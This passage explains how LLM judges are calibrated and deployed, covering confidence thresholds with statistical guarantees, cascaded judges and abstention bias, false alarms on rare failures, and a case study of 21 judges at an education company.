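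The method first needs a useful measure of confidence. The judge evaluates each pair several times, each time with a different set of human-labelled examples in its prompt, and the method averages the results into one probability. GPT-4 gave overconfident answers when asked directly how confident it was. On one dataset, this method more than halved the average gap between confidence and actual agreement.

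Human labels then determine how confident the judge must be:

1. The team collects labelled pairs, 500 in the main tests, and chooses a target, such as at most 15% disagreement with people.
2. It starts with a very high confidence threshold and counts the judge's disagreements on the labelled pairs above it.
3. It calculates an upper limit for the true disagreement rate, allowing for the small sample.
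4. It lowers the threshold in steps and stops before the upper limit exceeds the target.

Suppose 300 of the 500 pairs are above some threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 30 of them. The observed disagreement rate is 10% and the 90% upper limit is about 12.6%, so the threshold is acceptable. At a lower threshold, 400 pairs are above the threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 52. The observed rate of 13% meets the target, but the upper limit of about 15.4% does not, so the team keeps the higher threshold.

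The guarantee is that, with at least 90% probability, the judge will agree with people on at least 85% of the new pairs it decides. The probability reflects chance in which pairs were sampled for labelling. The guarantee does not cover any particular pair, and it holds only if new pairs come from the same source as the labelled ones.

To save money, the researchers used three judges in order of price and passed a pair to the next judge only when the cheaper one was unsure. If GPT-4, the most expensive, was also unsure, the system abstained. *Trust or Escalate* reports how many pairs the system decided:

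| Target agreement | Chatbot Arena | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79% | 78% |
| 85% | 63% | 68% |
| 90% | 48% | 56% |

GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of the Arena pairs when it had to decide all of them. The system met the 85% target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Setting GPT-4's threshold from the observed disagreement rate, with no allowance for chance, met the target in only 54% of them.

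The pairs on which the system abstained were also harder for people. On average, 82% of annotators chose the majority answer on those pairs, compared with 90% on the pairs it decided. Abstention is therefore a sensible way to direct human effort, but it can still leave people with a lot of work. If the company's judge abstained on 37% of 10,000 answers, the specialist would need about 370 hours to read those 3,700.

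The researchers also set thresholds using some models' answers and tested them on answers from other models. The system still met its targets more than 90% of the time, but at the 90% target it decided 32% of pairs instead of 48%. This experiment is encouraging for premise 5, but the mathematical guarantee doesn't cover a much stronger model released later.

Dorner and colleagues object that abstention can bias comparisons between models. Suppose two assistants, A and B, each give 800 good answers and 200 bad ones, and the judge agrees with the expert on every answer it grades. It grades all of A's answers, so A scores 80%. B's mistakes are more plausible, so the judge abstains on 100 of them, and B scores 800/900, or 89%, despite giving as many good answers as A.

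The company can remove this bias by having the specialist grade all the answers on which the judge abstained, or a random sample of them, and weighting the decided and abstained groups by their shares of all answers. For B, this gives 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 0% = 80%. A real judge also makes mistakes on the answers it decides, possibly more for one assistant than the other, so the specialist needs to grade a random sample of those too.

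### Rare failures and false alarms

Sending doubtful or failing outputs to people works less well as a product improves. The company's judge fails 60% of bad answers and 5% of good ones. When 20% of answers are bad, three quarters of the answers it fails are bad. If the assistant improves until only 1% are bad, the judge will correctly fail 60 answers in 10,000 and wrongly fail 495. Only 11% of the answers in the specialist's queue will then be bad, although the judge's error rates haven't changed.

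Suppose 10,000 outputs contain one real failure. A judge that catches it but wrongly fails 1% of good outputs (a specificity of 99%, counting failures as positives) will also raise about 100 false alarms (9,999 × 0.01). At ten answers an hour, the specialist would spend about ten hours finding one failure. For half the alarms to be real, the judge could wrongly fail only about one good output in 10,000.

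MagicSchool ran 21 LLM judges, each looking for one kind of failure, such as harmful content, false claims, excessive praise or a response that breaks off. Over six months, they flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. A second LLM judge did not confirm 94% of those flags.

Rohlfs and colleagues made three changes:

- **Repeated runs.** Most of the judges now grade a response three to five times, and only a response that fails every time goes into the main review queue. The program stops at the first pass, which keeps the cost close to that of a single run.
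- **A model for each judge.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on many questions of tone and teaching, and GPT-5.4 on mathematics and structure. One judge uses the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5.
- **Softer rubrics.** Depending on the judge, the new wording requires a failure to be unambiguous, requires it to dominate the response, or asks about the response as a whole instead of letting any item on a checklist trigger a fail. The old rubric for excessive praise could fail a response for three encouraging phrases, even if they were specific and came with corrections.

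The team tested the changes on 2,482 invented edge cases. Before the changes, the judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were real failures, a precision of 0.6%. Afterwards they raised 88, of which 43 were real, a precision of 49%. The share of cases flagged by the judge for shallow answers fell from 55% to 0.12%.

A judge that never flags anything also raises no false alarms, so the team needed evidence that the new settings still caught serious problems. It built a separate set of 570 severe failures, with 12 to 79 for each judge. People reviewed every case and dropped the borderline ones. Judges for the most critical failures, such as mishandling a student in crisis, had to catch every case in their set before the team would deploy them. All 21 judges did so, whereas one of the old judges had caught only 73%.

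The improvement in precision is too large to be an accident, but 49% is probably optimistic. The team chose its settings using the same 2,482 cases, and it used fixed rules to dismiss many of the old flags while checking all the new ones by hand. The team also made all three changes at once, so the study can't show which mattered most.

The evidence about missed failures is weaker. Even a perfect result on 12 cases is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%, and the cases were deliberately obvious. Requiring several fails in a row makes subtler failures easier to miss. If a judge has a 90% chance of catching a failure on each independent run, it will catch it on all five runs only 59% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this because their judges help staff decide what to fix, while separate systems moderate conversations in real time. They say the rule would be wrong for those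 systems.

Fresh random samples wouldn't fill this gap, because 100 random outputs have only about a 1% chance of including a one-in-10,000 failure. A team can use invented failures to test for such rare problems, but only for the kinds its experts have thought to write down.
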